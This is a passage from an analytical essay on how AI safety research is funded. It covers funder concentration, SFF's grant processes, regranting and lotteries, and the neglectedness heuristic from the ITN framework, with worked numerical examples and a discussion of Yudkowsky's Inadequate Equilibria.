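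Coefficient Giving also says it can usually point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in AI safety. If money flowed freely to the best projects, the ratio would be close to one. Part of the gap exists because Good Ventures doesn't want to support some good projects, such as the work of some conservative policy groups. Some grantees also limit how much they accept from any one source, so an extra dollar from someone else can let Good Ventures give another. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors when it published this estimate, so it had a reason to be optimistic, but it was also admitting that its own main donor leaves some of the best opportunities unfunded.

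More funders would make it less likely that all of them reject a good research direction, but more likely that at least one accepts a bad one. Suppose each funder rejects 30 per cent of good directions and accepts 30 per cent of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Independent funders | Chance that nobody funds a good direction | Chance that somebody funds a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
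| 2 | 9% | 51% |
| 3 | 3% | 66% |
| 12 | less than 0.001% | 99% |

Having more funders is well worth it if a bad project would only waste a little money, but not if it could do serious harm, for example by publishing a dangerous method, because the most optimistic funder then decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Most AI safety research seems closer to the harmless case, which favours having more funders, but some policy advocacy and some work on dangerous capabilities may be closer to the harmful one.

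### When Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking. They included research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and work on the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects.

Good Ventures said that its leaders were stretched too thin and that its decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". It also said that the foundation, not the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had made the decision. The donor can overrule all the grantmakers at once, however independently they judge.

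The largest funder said it left these directions mainly because it had run out of attention, but someone who watched only the money might reasonably have concluded that it had lost faith in them. Funders don't always give their real reasons, so this explanation may be partly diplomatic, but a withdrawal is clearly a less reliable signal than it appears.

A small field can get most of its income from a twentieth of a large foundation's giving. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the decision, one commenter said that Good Ventures had supported much of the invertebrate and wild-animal work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, over the previous 18 months. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, but the organisation's other invertebrate and wild-animal projects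 had no secure funding.

Research on digital minds did better. In May 2025, about a year after the withdrawal, Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund launched a joint programme of fellowships and grants, announced in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* calls this the first large-scale funding call specifically for the subject. It also reports that Good Ventures appears open to supporting such work again. Longview issued another call in 2026, with a July deadline, according to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026).

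The replacement was incomplete and somewhat unstable. After the first call closed, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* page listed about $2.5 million of vetted projects that were still unfunded. The Navigation Fund later passed its part of the work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

The digital minds case is weak evidence that other donors will step in when a large one leaves a good direction, because interest in the subject was rising anyway. Anthropic had hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI models and devoted 22 of the 123 pages in its report on Claude 4 to the subject. A direction without that kind of publicity might have gone much longer without new funding, and its researchers would have found other jobs in the meantime.

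### Whether to give large grants to a few people

A field can have many funders and still give most of its money to a minority of its researchers. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) studied 12,720 researchers in Québec. More than 900 organisations gave them grants between 1998 and 2012, although six research councils supplied about half of the money. In health and the social sciences, a fifth of the researchers received about four-fifths of the funding.

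Mongeon and colleagues compared each researcher's yearly funding, K, with their output, Q, using the formula

$$\ln Q=\ln\alpha+\beta\ln K$$

A β of 1 means that a researcher with twice the money publishes twice as many papers, and a β below 1 means that returns diminish. In health research β was 0.252 for the number of papers, so doubling a researcher's funding went with about 19 per cent more papers (2^0.252 ≈ 1.19). The table gives the same calculation for all three fields, with and without the researchers who had an unusually strong influence on the result.

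| Field | Extra papers with twice the funding | Extra papers without the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 19% | 32% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 25% | 90% |
| Social sciences | 14% | 56% |

Returns to funding diminished in every case, but the size of the effect depends heavily on a few outliers, including the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In the natural sciences, these 20 received about 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published about five times as many papers. Without the outliers, returns in that field were nearly constant for papers, and highly cited papers more than doubled when funding doubled.

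Mongeon and colleagues recommend smaller grants to more people if the aim is more papers and citations. They do not claim that the money caused the differences in output. Many of the best-funded researchers in the natural sciences were deans or heads of department, who may have put their names on applications for research that their colleagues did.

This is weak evidence against Coefficient Giving's recent move towards larger grants, because a $160 million grant to an organisation can pay for many researchers, while most of the Québec grants supported individual professors and their teams. But it suggests that a funder should check whether the next $10 million for a favourite grantee would achieve more than ten $1 million grants to people who have no funding.

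### Giving evaluators separate budgets

SFF relies on very few donors but tries to keep its evaluators' judgements separate. In its "S-Process", each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. Donors make similar estimates of the value of trusting each evaluator, and software simulates many ways of delegating the money among them. Evaluators discuss the applications and can revise their estimates, so their judgements aren't fully independent. But they don't have to agree, and the process deliberately favours projects that at least one of them is excited about.

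Suppose two evaluators score three projects out of ten. One gives the projects 9, 1 and 6, and the other gives them 1, 9 and 6. A committee that averages the scores will choose the third project, which neither evaluator ranked first. If each evaluator has a separate budget, one will choose the first project and the other will choose the second.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports recommendations from twelve evaluators, who worked in three groups called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Of the 80 grantees listed, 54 received a recommendation from exactly one track, and only three received one from all three tracks. A single committee would probably have turned down many of the 54. But the split doesn't measure disagreement alone, because the tracks had different aims and one track may have ignored a good project because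 it expected another to fund it.

Relying on one enthusiast weakens quality control. SFF lets evaluators publicly object to a grant, but in 2024 one grant stayed on the list despite two objections. In 2026, according to Manifund, the chief executive of the company that runs SFF's process admitted the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company also declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended.

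The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now consults a panel of outside organisations about disputed grants. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that the panel cannot decide grants, although early messages to evaluators wrongly suggested that it could veto them. The panel may catch harmful projects, but it could also make the evaluators' choices more alike if they start to avoid anything it might dislike. Three of the four organisations that SFF has named as members were on its 2024 list of grantees, so they may not be neutral.

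The process also takes a lot of work. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recent evaluator calls it slow and a bad experience for both applicants and evaluators. The evaluator thinks the resulting grants are moderately good. They probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Lightcone Commons is trying to keep the benefits and reduce the work with a similar process that it hopes to eventually run every month.

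### Letting individuals decide alone

SFF also lets about 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, approve grants on their own. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) puts their average budget at around $500,000 and their combined budget at about $20 million, all from Tallinn. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed consideration in the next full round, so an unusual project needs the support of only one Speculator to be considered.

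The evaluators in that round later decide how much of each Speculator's budget to restore. Suppose a Speculator has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to a new institute. In SFF's example, the evaluators judge the grant to be worth $33,000 of the most valuable spending in the round, and Tallinn's budget for refills is large enough to multiply this by three. The Speculator gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000. If the evaluators had judged the grant worthless, the Speculator would have had $150,000 left.

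This provides some quality control without a committee, because people whose grants look bad gradually lose influence. But it rewards Speculators for predicting the evaluators' opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that the best way to increase a budget is to make grants that the next round will value highly. A Speculator who knows something the evaluators don't will lose money for acting on it, unless the project's value becomes clear before that round. Rewarding grants several years later, once there are results, would encourage more independence, but it would take much longer to find out which Speculators are good at choosing grants.

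Regranting gives several people their own budgets to make grants without a central committee. Manifund does this with about two full-time staff and can pay out a grant within days. It funded about 167 projects between January and the start of November 2026, although some of that money came directly from donors rather than through regrantors.

In August 2023 four of its regrantors gave the research group Timaeus its initial funding, $143,000 in total. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. The early money may well have been essential to what looks like an impressive success, but this is one of the best results from several years of grants. The later grant shows that Coefficient Giving liked the work, but it doesn't yet show that the research was valuable. If we judge regrantors by whether the largest funder later agrees with them,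 we mostly reward them for spotting its preferences early.

Regrantors can use what they know about particular people and projects, which a central office would struggle to collect. They may also favour their friends, and a bad decision has fewer chances of being caught. Manifund deals with this partly by publishing its grants, but this lets later regrantors copy earlier ones. SFF's Speculators likewise have to tell one another what they have approved. Both organisations could withhold decisions until a fixed date and publish them together, though this would make it harder to avoid paying for the same project twice.

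### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and then draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants for over a decade, and the British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to separate applications that its reviewers can't rank.

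A grant round in AI safety shows where a lottery might help. According to Manifund, an initiative called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in 2026. Reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, but there was money for only 33 projects. A lottery among the 91 would have given each a 36 per cent chance and kept grantmakers' tastes out of the final choice.

The disadvantage of a lottery depends on how well reviewers can tell good proposals from very good ones. Suppose 30 of the 91 endorsed projects would succeed. A random draw of 33 would include about 11 of them. If careful reviewers could choose 33 projects of which 40 per cent succeeded, they would find about 13, so the lottery would fund about two fewer successes but save the reviewers' time. If reviewers are no better than chance at this stage, as the first-round scores in *TASTE* suggest they sometimes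 are, the lottery would be expected to fund as many successes as they would.

A lottery can't make a field's funding fully independent, because someone still has to decide which applications are good enough to enter. If that person dislikes a research direction, no applications to pursue it will reach the draw. Applicants who expect this may still write the proposals they think the reviewers want.

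Lotteries do make it easier to learn from funding decisions. Winners are drawn at random from the projects that passed the first review, so later funders have less reason to treat them as better than the losers, as reviewers may have done after the Dutch competition described earlier. A funder can also compare winners with losers a few years later to see what its money achieved, without worrying that the winners were better to begin with.

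Researchers seem willing to accept lotteries for some grants. In a 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues of applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63 per cent thought random selection was acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40 per cent supported it for other kinds of grant.

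## Neglectedness as a reason to enter a direction

People in effective altruism call a research direction neglected when few people work on it and it receives little money. They more often see such a direction as an opportunity than as one that others have considered and turned down, because they expect a newcomer to find better work still undone there than in a crowded direction.

The standard form of this idea is the ITN (importance, tractability and neglectedness) framework. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the project that became Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version for people who want to do good through their careers. Both versions compare whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming. *Unsolved Problems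 in ML Safety* (2021) applies the same three factors to research, rating open problems in machine-learning safety on each.

### Three factors that multiply

80,000 Hours wants to know how much good one more person or dollar would do. That is hard to estimate in one step, so it splits the quantity into three:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}}_{\text{solvability}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

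The percentage of the problem solved is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, which leaves the left-hand side.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, that 100 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 10 per cent of it. Each percentage point solved then does 10 units of good. On average over the doubling, each 1 per cent increase in staff solves 0.1 per cent of the problem. One extra person is a 1 per cent increase, so that person does 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 unit of good. If only ten people worked on the problem and doubling their number still solved 10 per cent of it, an extra person would be a 10 per cent increase and would do 10 units.

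Since the terms cancel, the formula is true by definition. Some critics conclude that the middle terms are unnecessary. The usual reply is that the parts may be easier to estimate than the whole, and that someone who estimates all three has left nothing out. But the formula can't establish that neglected problems are better. That depends on the example's assumption that the doubling "still solved 10 per cent". If doubling the resources in a crowded field tends to solve more than doubling them in an empty one, the crowded field's high solvability offsets its low neglectedness.

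80,000 Hours scores problems on each factor, with two extra points meaning a tenfold difference. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, one with ten staff 10, and one with a single person 12. On this scale, the three researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda would score about 11, and the 100 to 200 people who reverse-engineer neural networks would score between 7.4 and 8. That gap of 3 to 3.7 points would not be enough on its own, because 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a comparison only when the total scores differ by at least 4.

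The formula fails for a direction that nobody works on, because adding one person is an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. It also warns that people who use the factors informally can count the same advantage twice. They may rate a direction highly for neglectedness because few people work on it, and again for tractability because nobody has done the easy work yet.

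### Why each doubling might buy the same gain

80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that every doubling of resources buys the same gain. If V measures a direction's value and R the resources it has received, the total benefit is V ln R plus a constant, and the next unit of resources is worth

$$\frac{d}{dR}\left(V\ln R\right)=\frac{V}{R}$$

The next dollar spent on a research direction is worth the direction's value divided by its current resources. If two directions are equally valuable, taking one from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as taking the other from $10 million to $20 million, so a dollar achieves ten times as much in the smaller one.

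Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns should look roughly like this in any field with many separate problems. The argument holds only if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, difficulty has little connection to benefit, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. For example, a field might have nine equally useful problems, of which three take one year of work each, three take ten years and three take a hundred. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve three problems in the first 3 years of work, three more in the next 30 and the last three in the next 300, so each roughly tenfold increase in effort yields three more solutions.

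The pattern also holds when researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, and divided effort equally among the unsolved ones. After 1,000 units of effort, the next unit achieved about a quarter as much as it had after 200 units. A logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. The rule fit less well as the problems ran out. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas the rule predicts a factor of 2.

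Some evidence from real research suggests that returns are logarithmic. If they are, output should grow linearly when resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing spending. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Neither case is conclusive. Drug development, for example, may have become more expensive for reasons other than a shortage of easy discoveries.

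The rule also seems less accurate for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. It isn't clear how well a count of good contributors measures progress. If one direction has thirty times as many people as another of equal value, logarithmic returns make a newcomer thirty times as useful in the smaller one. With square-root returns, the next unit is worth V/(2√R), so the newcomer is only about five and a half times as useful there. Much of AI safety is young enough that the smaller figure is the better guess.

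### What the others know

So far the two directions have been equally valuable, but a newcomer doesn't know that. Split a direction's value into the part the newcomer can see, P, and an unknown part, U, which averages zero across directions that look alike. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of resources is worth

$$\text{marginal impact}=\frac{P+U}{R}=(P+U)\times N$$

where N, the neglectedness, is 1/R. Whether a small R is good news depends on how other people chose where to put their resources.

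If the others chose at random, the size of a direction has no connection with U, so the newcomer can ignore U and the expected impact is P × N. Of two directions that look equally good, the one with a tenth of the resources is ten times as good a place for the next dollar. The same holds if the others chose for reasons unrelated to value, such as where they studied.

Usually, though, other researchers know something the newcomer doesn't, so U tends to be higher in the directions they have chosen. Suppose two directions both look worth 10 to the newcomer, and one has ten researchers while the other has 100. If the researchers' private signals have guided their choices well enough that the true values average 6 and 20, the next person would add 0.6 in the small direction and 0.2 in the large one. The small direction is still better, but by a factor of three instead of ten.

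The heuristic fails completely if everyone else shares the newcomer's values, is well informed and allocates money carefully. They would move money to wherever it did more good, until an extra dollar achieved the same in every funded direction. A direction would then go unfunded only if even its first dollar would achieve less than that, so the most neglected directions would be the worst.

No research field is like that, and 80,000 Hours argues that society's ways of doing good are far from efficient. But it acknowledges that neglectedness is a good sign only when others have neglected something for bad reasons. The reason for the neglect is therefore more useful to know than the amount. A difference in values is among the best reasons to look for. If other people fund causes in proportion to how much they value them, someone who values one cause five times as highly as they do will find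 the next dollar spent on it worth five times as much. 80,000 Hours gives the interests of future generations as its main example.

Neglectedness is a better guide to choosing a field than to choosing a direction within it. If others avoid some work only because they don't share a newcomer's values, the newcomer has no reason to reconsider. But most people in AI safety want roughly the same outcome and disagree about what will bring it about, so they are more likely to avoid a direction because they expect it to fail, and they may be right. Within a field, a newcomer has better reason to discount other people's absence when it has nothing to do with their judgement of the work, for example when a cascade started with two unlucky pilot experiments or a single funder has narrow taste. 80,000 Hours adds that academics tend to neglect new fields and questions that fall between two disciplines.

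### Whether the crowd over- or underreacts

A crowd in a research direction is evidence that the direction is valuable, but it also causes diminishing returns. Suppose one direction has value V = 1 and another has V = 4, and each receives resources R = V^k, where k measures how strongly people respond to value. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar in a direction is worth V/R, which equals V^(1 − k).

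| How people respond to value | Resources in the two directions | Worth of the next dollar in each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (k = 1) | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
| Too strongly (k = 2) | 1 and 16 | 1 and ¼ |
| Too weakly (k = 0.5) | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

In every row, the popular direction is four times as valuable. If people respond in proportion to value, a newcomer can choose either direction. If they overreact, the newcomer should choose the neglected direction, even though it is less valuable, and if they underreact, the newcomer should join the crowd. The newcomer can't decide from a head count alone, because the choice also depends on k, which describes how the people choosing between the directions respond.

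The cases described earlier give weak evidence of both kinds of error. In Olszewski's model of citations, the ideal split between two topics was two to one, but researchers chasing citations pushed it to three to one. If we treat the ideal split as the ratio of the topics' values, k is about 1.6. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, was slow to increase its spending on technical safety research after deciding the work had become more productive, which is consistent with a k below 1. The same people may well react too slowly when a direction first becomes promising and overreact a few years later.

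The break-even point also depends on how fast returns diminish. If returns grow with the square root of resources, as Wagner-Döbler found in young fields, the value of the next dollar is proportional to V divided by the square root of R. Sixteen times the resources then offsets four times the value, so the crowd that overreacted in the table would have divided its resources correctly, and a newcomer would be wrong to call the result a bubble. Real crowds also make mistakes that no value of k describes, such as putting the most people on the worse direction.

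### Work that pays off only when it is complete

Critics have found several kinds of problem where early work isn't worth more than later work. A vaccine that is 90 per cent finished protects nobody. If a project needs 1,000 hours of work and delivers all its benefit at the end, every hour is equally necessary, so it makes little sense to value the early hours more. The same could be true of a proof, or of an alignment technique that is useless until it is reliable.

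Diminishing returns reappear when nobody knows how much work a problem needs. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on such problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, should often be roughly logarithmic in the effort invested. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000 years of work. After 10 years without success, three possibilities remain, so the next 90 years have a one in three chance of solving it, or about 0.37 per cent for each year. After 100 years without success, the next 900 have an even chance, or less than 0.06 per cent for each year. A year of work on a problem that has had 10 years of study is almost seven times as likely to solve it as a year on one that has had 100, because long effort without success is evidence that a problem is hard.

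80,000 Hours likewise scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10 per cent reduction. Both replies depend on not knowing the minimum cost, though. In early 2020 nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for COVID-19, but anyone could see that $2 million would not develop one and distribute it to billions of people. When the minimum cost is known, it is a better guide than a general rule about doublings.

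### Directions that are too neglected

The first person in a new direction has no textbook, no mentor and no colleagues with relevant experience. They may have to start an organisation staffed by beginners and explain to donors why a subject new to them deserves money. One animal advocate ran into these difficulties with the welfare of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. At first, it had seemed purely an advantage that hardly anyone worked on either problem.

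Returns may follow an S-shaped curve, rising while people build the foundations and falling once the easy work is done. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that the usual argument for neglected causes depends on returns always diminishing, and that simple rules no longer hold when returns increase. Feng makes a similar objection about efforts to replace animal products, arguing that moving resources elsewhere because the area is no longer neglected could delay large benefits.

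When returns increase as more people join a direction, the right choice depends on how much someone can contribute. Suppose an empty direction produces nothing until five people work on it, and each person after that adds 10 units of good, while each newcomer to an established direction adds 3. A lone researcher should join the established direction, because they would achieve nothing in the empty one. But a funder who can hire ten people would get 50 units from the empty direction and only 30 from the established one. The lone researcher might still go first if others were likely to follow, and Feng mentions that money given to a neglected area can draw in other donors.

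80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more likely inside organisations and doubts that it is common for whole problems. It also argues that the first work on a problem has an extra benefit, because it shows whether the problem is easier than people had assumed. This reply is more convincing for a broad problem than for a research direction with three people in it, which is closer in size to an organisation. Getting started should take less work where skills carry over. Someone who moves from reverse-engineering neural networks to an empty direction that also uses small trained models can bring most of their tools, unlike someone who starts a new branch of mathematics.

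According to *ITN framework*, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a more general fix, which is to replace neglectedness with "leverage", or how the work already done on a problem affects the value of more work. Leverage can cover constant and increasing returns as well as diminishing ones. But it has to be estimated separately for each problem, which is harder than counting the people already working on it.

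### Personal fit

Personal fit may far outweigh neglectedness, because people differ so much in what they can contribute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Its scoring system gives up to 4 points for personal fit, which represents a factor of 100. That is larger than the ratio of head counts between the two AI safety directions. A gifted experimenter with no talent for abstract mathematics should probably not join the learning-theoretic agenda, however few people work on it.

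*How Good Is NLP?* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to research on language technology and includes each researcher's fit with a topic in the calculation. Each researcher has their own probability of succeeding at each topic, and chooses the one where their work would bring the largest expected improvement. That improvement also depends on other people's abilities. If a field already has many highly competent researchers, even another good group may add little.

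Fit is less important for donors, because their money is as useful as anyone else's. 80,000 Hours also warns that people underestimate how good they could become at a new problem and how much they could come to care about it. A newcomer who has only tried the popular direction will seem best suited to it, so a few months of work on something else may be more useful than carefully comparing scores.

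### Which resources to count

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes three things the word can mean: that more resources would allow promising work to go ahead, that other people care about a cause less than you do, or that few people and dollars go to it now. Oesterheld argues that only the first really matters. People use the other two as substitutes because they are easier to measure. But estimating the value of the next dollar from them requires a curve of diminishing returns, and these curves differ in scale and shape. For example, ten researchers may be plenty for a question that one team could settle in a year, but far too few for a general theory of intelligent agents.

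Oesterheld also notes that how neglected a direction is depends on the work it will receive in the future. Suppose two equally valuable directions will both be needed in ten years. One has received 10 researcher-years of work so far and the other 100, but the first is expected to become fashionable and receive another 490, while the second is expected to receive another 400. Both would then end up with 500. If only the total matters, an extra year of work is worth the same in each, and the first direction is no more neglected than the second. *About the neglectedness of longtermism and future work* similarly argues that people who call the long-term future neglected tend to leave out the work that future generations will do themselves.

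80,000 Hours has no general solution, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. Expected growth is also a reason to start soon, however. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that work on reducing existential risks is usually worth more when done early, partly because more people will probably join later. A problem may also arrive sooner than expected, before they join. If there were some chance that both directions in the example would be needed next year, the one with 10 researcher-years behind it would be the better choice after all.

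How neglected a direction looks also depends on where someone draws its boundaries. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. AI safety has thousands of people if we count the whole field, or a handful if we count only one technique applied to one kind of model. *Everything is neglected* argues that most of the usual ways of calling a cause neglected are unhelpful, and suggests comparing a cause with the others a donor might realistically fund.

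Boundaries distort an estimate of neglectedness less if the same ones apply to both value and resources. Suppose a direction is worth 100 and has 100 researchers, so its value per researcher is 1. If we divide it into ten equal parts, each part is worth 10 and has ten researchers, so the ratio is still 1. But comparing the value of the whole direction with the number of researchers in one part inflates the ratio to 10. A grant applicant can easily make this mistake, for instance by explaining why alignment matters and then reporting that only ten people use the proposed method.

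Parts are rarely equal, however, and dividing a direction more finely can reveal a real gap. If one part is worth 40 and has only two researchers, its ratio is 20. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors, 2023) therefore recommends counting the resources that go to each solution instead of each problem, because most of the money spent on a popular problem may go to ineffective work. But neighbouring work may have already used up the easy gains. Most progress against ageing, for example, has probably come from general biomedical research rather than from the few people who study ageing directly. 80,000 Hours accounts for this indirect work by lowering the solvability score, which is sensible but moves most of the difficulty to the factor that is hardest to estimate.

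### Judging importance and tractability directly

Because neglectedness needs so many corrections, some effective altruists would drop it and ask how much good the next project would do. They complain that people dismiss good ideas by saying "but that's not neglected", when a closer look might show that the existing projects are poor. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy found Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design to support. The critics add that an entrepreneur would hardly treat a large investment in an industry as a reason to stay out of it.

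*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defends the three factors but agrees that researchers give too much weight to neglectedness. It is often the easiest of the three to estimate, so people fall into the streetlight effect and use it as a threshold, ruling out any problem that others already work on. They should multiply the factors instead. A direction with five times as many people is still the better choice if it is ten times as valuable.

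The case for keeping neglectedness as a criterion is partly practical. Judging a direction directly takes a lot of work and is often unreliable, as *TASTE* showed. Someone with seventy directions to consider can't investigate them all, but counting the people working on each takes almost no effort. It makes sense to use neglectedness to shorten the list, then stop relying on it once there are specific projects to examine.

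A newcomer has to ask what would happen if they didn't join. A project can be important and easy and still not be worth joining if three other groups would do it equally well next month. The number of people working on similar problems is some evidence of this, but asking those groups what they plan to do is better.

### When everyone follows the same advice

Neglectedness describes the value of the next person or dollar, so it can mislead people who act on it at the same time. Suppose two equally valuable directions have 10 and 90 researchers, and returns are logarithmic. Each of 200 newcomers calculates that they would do nine times as much good in the smaller direction. If they all join it, it will have 210 researchers, and the next person would do more than twice as much good in the other direction. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns of this kind of sudden overcrowding.

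The problem disappears if the newcomers decide one at a time and can see an up-to-date count. They would fill the smaller direction until both had 90 people and then divide themselves evenly, ending with 150 in each. Publishing head counts can therefore help people spread out when they already know what the directions are worth, but it can set off a cascade when they don't. Someone who sees a rising count has to decide whether it is mainly evidence that the direction is valuable or mainly a sign that less of its value is left.

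80,000 Hours recommends that a group acting together work out the ideal number of people for each problem, and that each member then ask where they have an advantage over the others. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* goes further and calls the three factors unsuitable for whole research communities, influential researchers and grantmakers, because popular problems would soon become neglected if everyone left them. This may be too strict for a small grantmaker, whose budget, like one person's career, adds only marginally to a field. But Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of AI safety's philanthropic funding in 2026, so its own grants will largely determine which directions count as neglected next year.

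## Overlooked or rejected: what neglected directions turn out to be worth

A shortage of researchers is good for a newcomer only if people stay away for bad reasons. A direction may be overlooked because nobody has examined it. It may be rejected because people examined it and found little. Or it may be unrewarded, because people can see its value but would gain nothing by pursuing it. All three look alike from the outside because each has few papers, grants or colleagues.

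### Telling the reasons apart

| Why the direction is empty | What a newcomer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Overlooked | No record of an attempt, tools that are new or come from another field, and specialists who have no ready objection |
| Rejected | Abandoned projects, published failures, and specialists who separately raise the same specific objection |
| Unrewarded | Specialists who praise the idea but work on something else, people pursuing it unpaid, and attempts that stopped when the money did |

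Researchers seldom publish failures, so a rejected direction can look overlooked to someone who only searches the literature. Asking a few specialists what they have tried is an easy way to check. Organisations can also help by publishing what they turned down, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for some of the charities it has considered.

Rejections can also go out of date. The 1954 study of stomach ulcers described earlier was a real attempt with a clear result, but its stain could not show the bacterium responsible. A newcomer who finds an old failure should ask whether today's tools would give the same result.

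The emptiness of a direction is strong evidence against it only if people have looked and would have acted on what they saw. Suppose one in five ideas of some kind is good, and someone who examines a bad idea takes it up anyway 10 per cent of the time. If there is a 90 per cent chance that someone competent has looked, and that person would take up a good idea 80 per cent of the time, the odds that an empty direction is good are

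$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{1-0.9\times0.8}{1-0.9\times0.1}\approx 0.077$$

which is a probability of about 7 per cent. The table varies the two assumptions.

| Chance that someone competent has looked | Chance that they would take up a good idea | Chance that an empty direction is good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 7% |
| 10% | 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% |

In the last two rows the newcomer should barely change their mind, because a good direction would probably be empty too. Likewise, learning that someone looked at a direction and abandoned it lowers the probability that it is good to about 5 per cent if people usually take up good ideas, but leaves it at about 18 per cent if they rarely do. So it is worth finding out why the person left.

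### Yudkowsky on the absence of work

*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the fullest account of when to draw this inference. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, retells a joke about two economists who see a $20 bill on the street. One says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. That reasoning is silly on a quiet street, but a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of a busy railway station probably is fake or glued down.

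Yudkowsky thinks overlooked mistakes are rarest in the short-term pricing of large companies' shares. Thousands of able people look for them, and anyone who finds one can make money by trading on it, which corrects the price. An amateur who thinks they have spotted an error should therefore assume they are wrong. Yudkowsky's example of the opposite is the Bank of Japan. One committee sets its policy, and its members earn no bonus if the economy improves. An outsider who spots a mistake can neither fix it nor profit from it, so it can last for years even if many economists can see it.

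The book sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In the first, the people who decide are not the people who would benefit. In the second, the people who decide can't reliably get information that others have. In the third, everyone would gain by changing together, but anyone who changes alone loses. A young researcher who thinks a popular method is a dead end may be in the third situation, because the reviewers and employers all use that method.

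Research lies somewhere between the stock market and the central bank. Anyone may start on a new problem, but they need a salary, and their reward depends on what reviewers and funders already value. Academics did almost no work on AI alignment before 2015, and Yudkowsky asks whether this should have persuaded him that there was nothing useful to do. By the book's logic, it should have persuaded him only if academics who found a good problem there would have been rewarded for working on it.

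This kind of reasoning can be misused to dismiss any expert who disagrees. A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, warns that careless cynics will find dysfunction wherever they look. Yudkowsky suggests checking what else a cynical explanation predicts. For example, American babies were dying of liver damage because a safer feeding formula was illegal to sell across state lines. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch the formula from a hospital in Boston, which would be unlikely if the problem were that parents didn't care much. Similarly, anyone who claims that a research direction is valuable but unrewarded should be able to find a few people pursuing it at their own expense.

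The chapter also argues that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. A neglected direction with one or two well-qualified advocates is therefore a safer bet than one a newcomer thought of alone.

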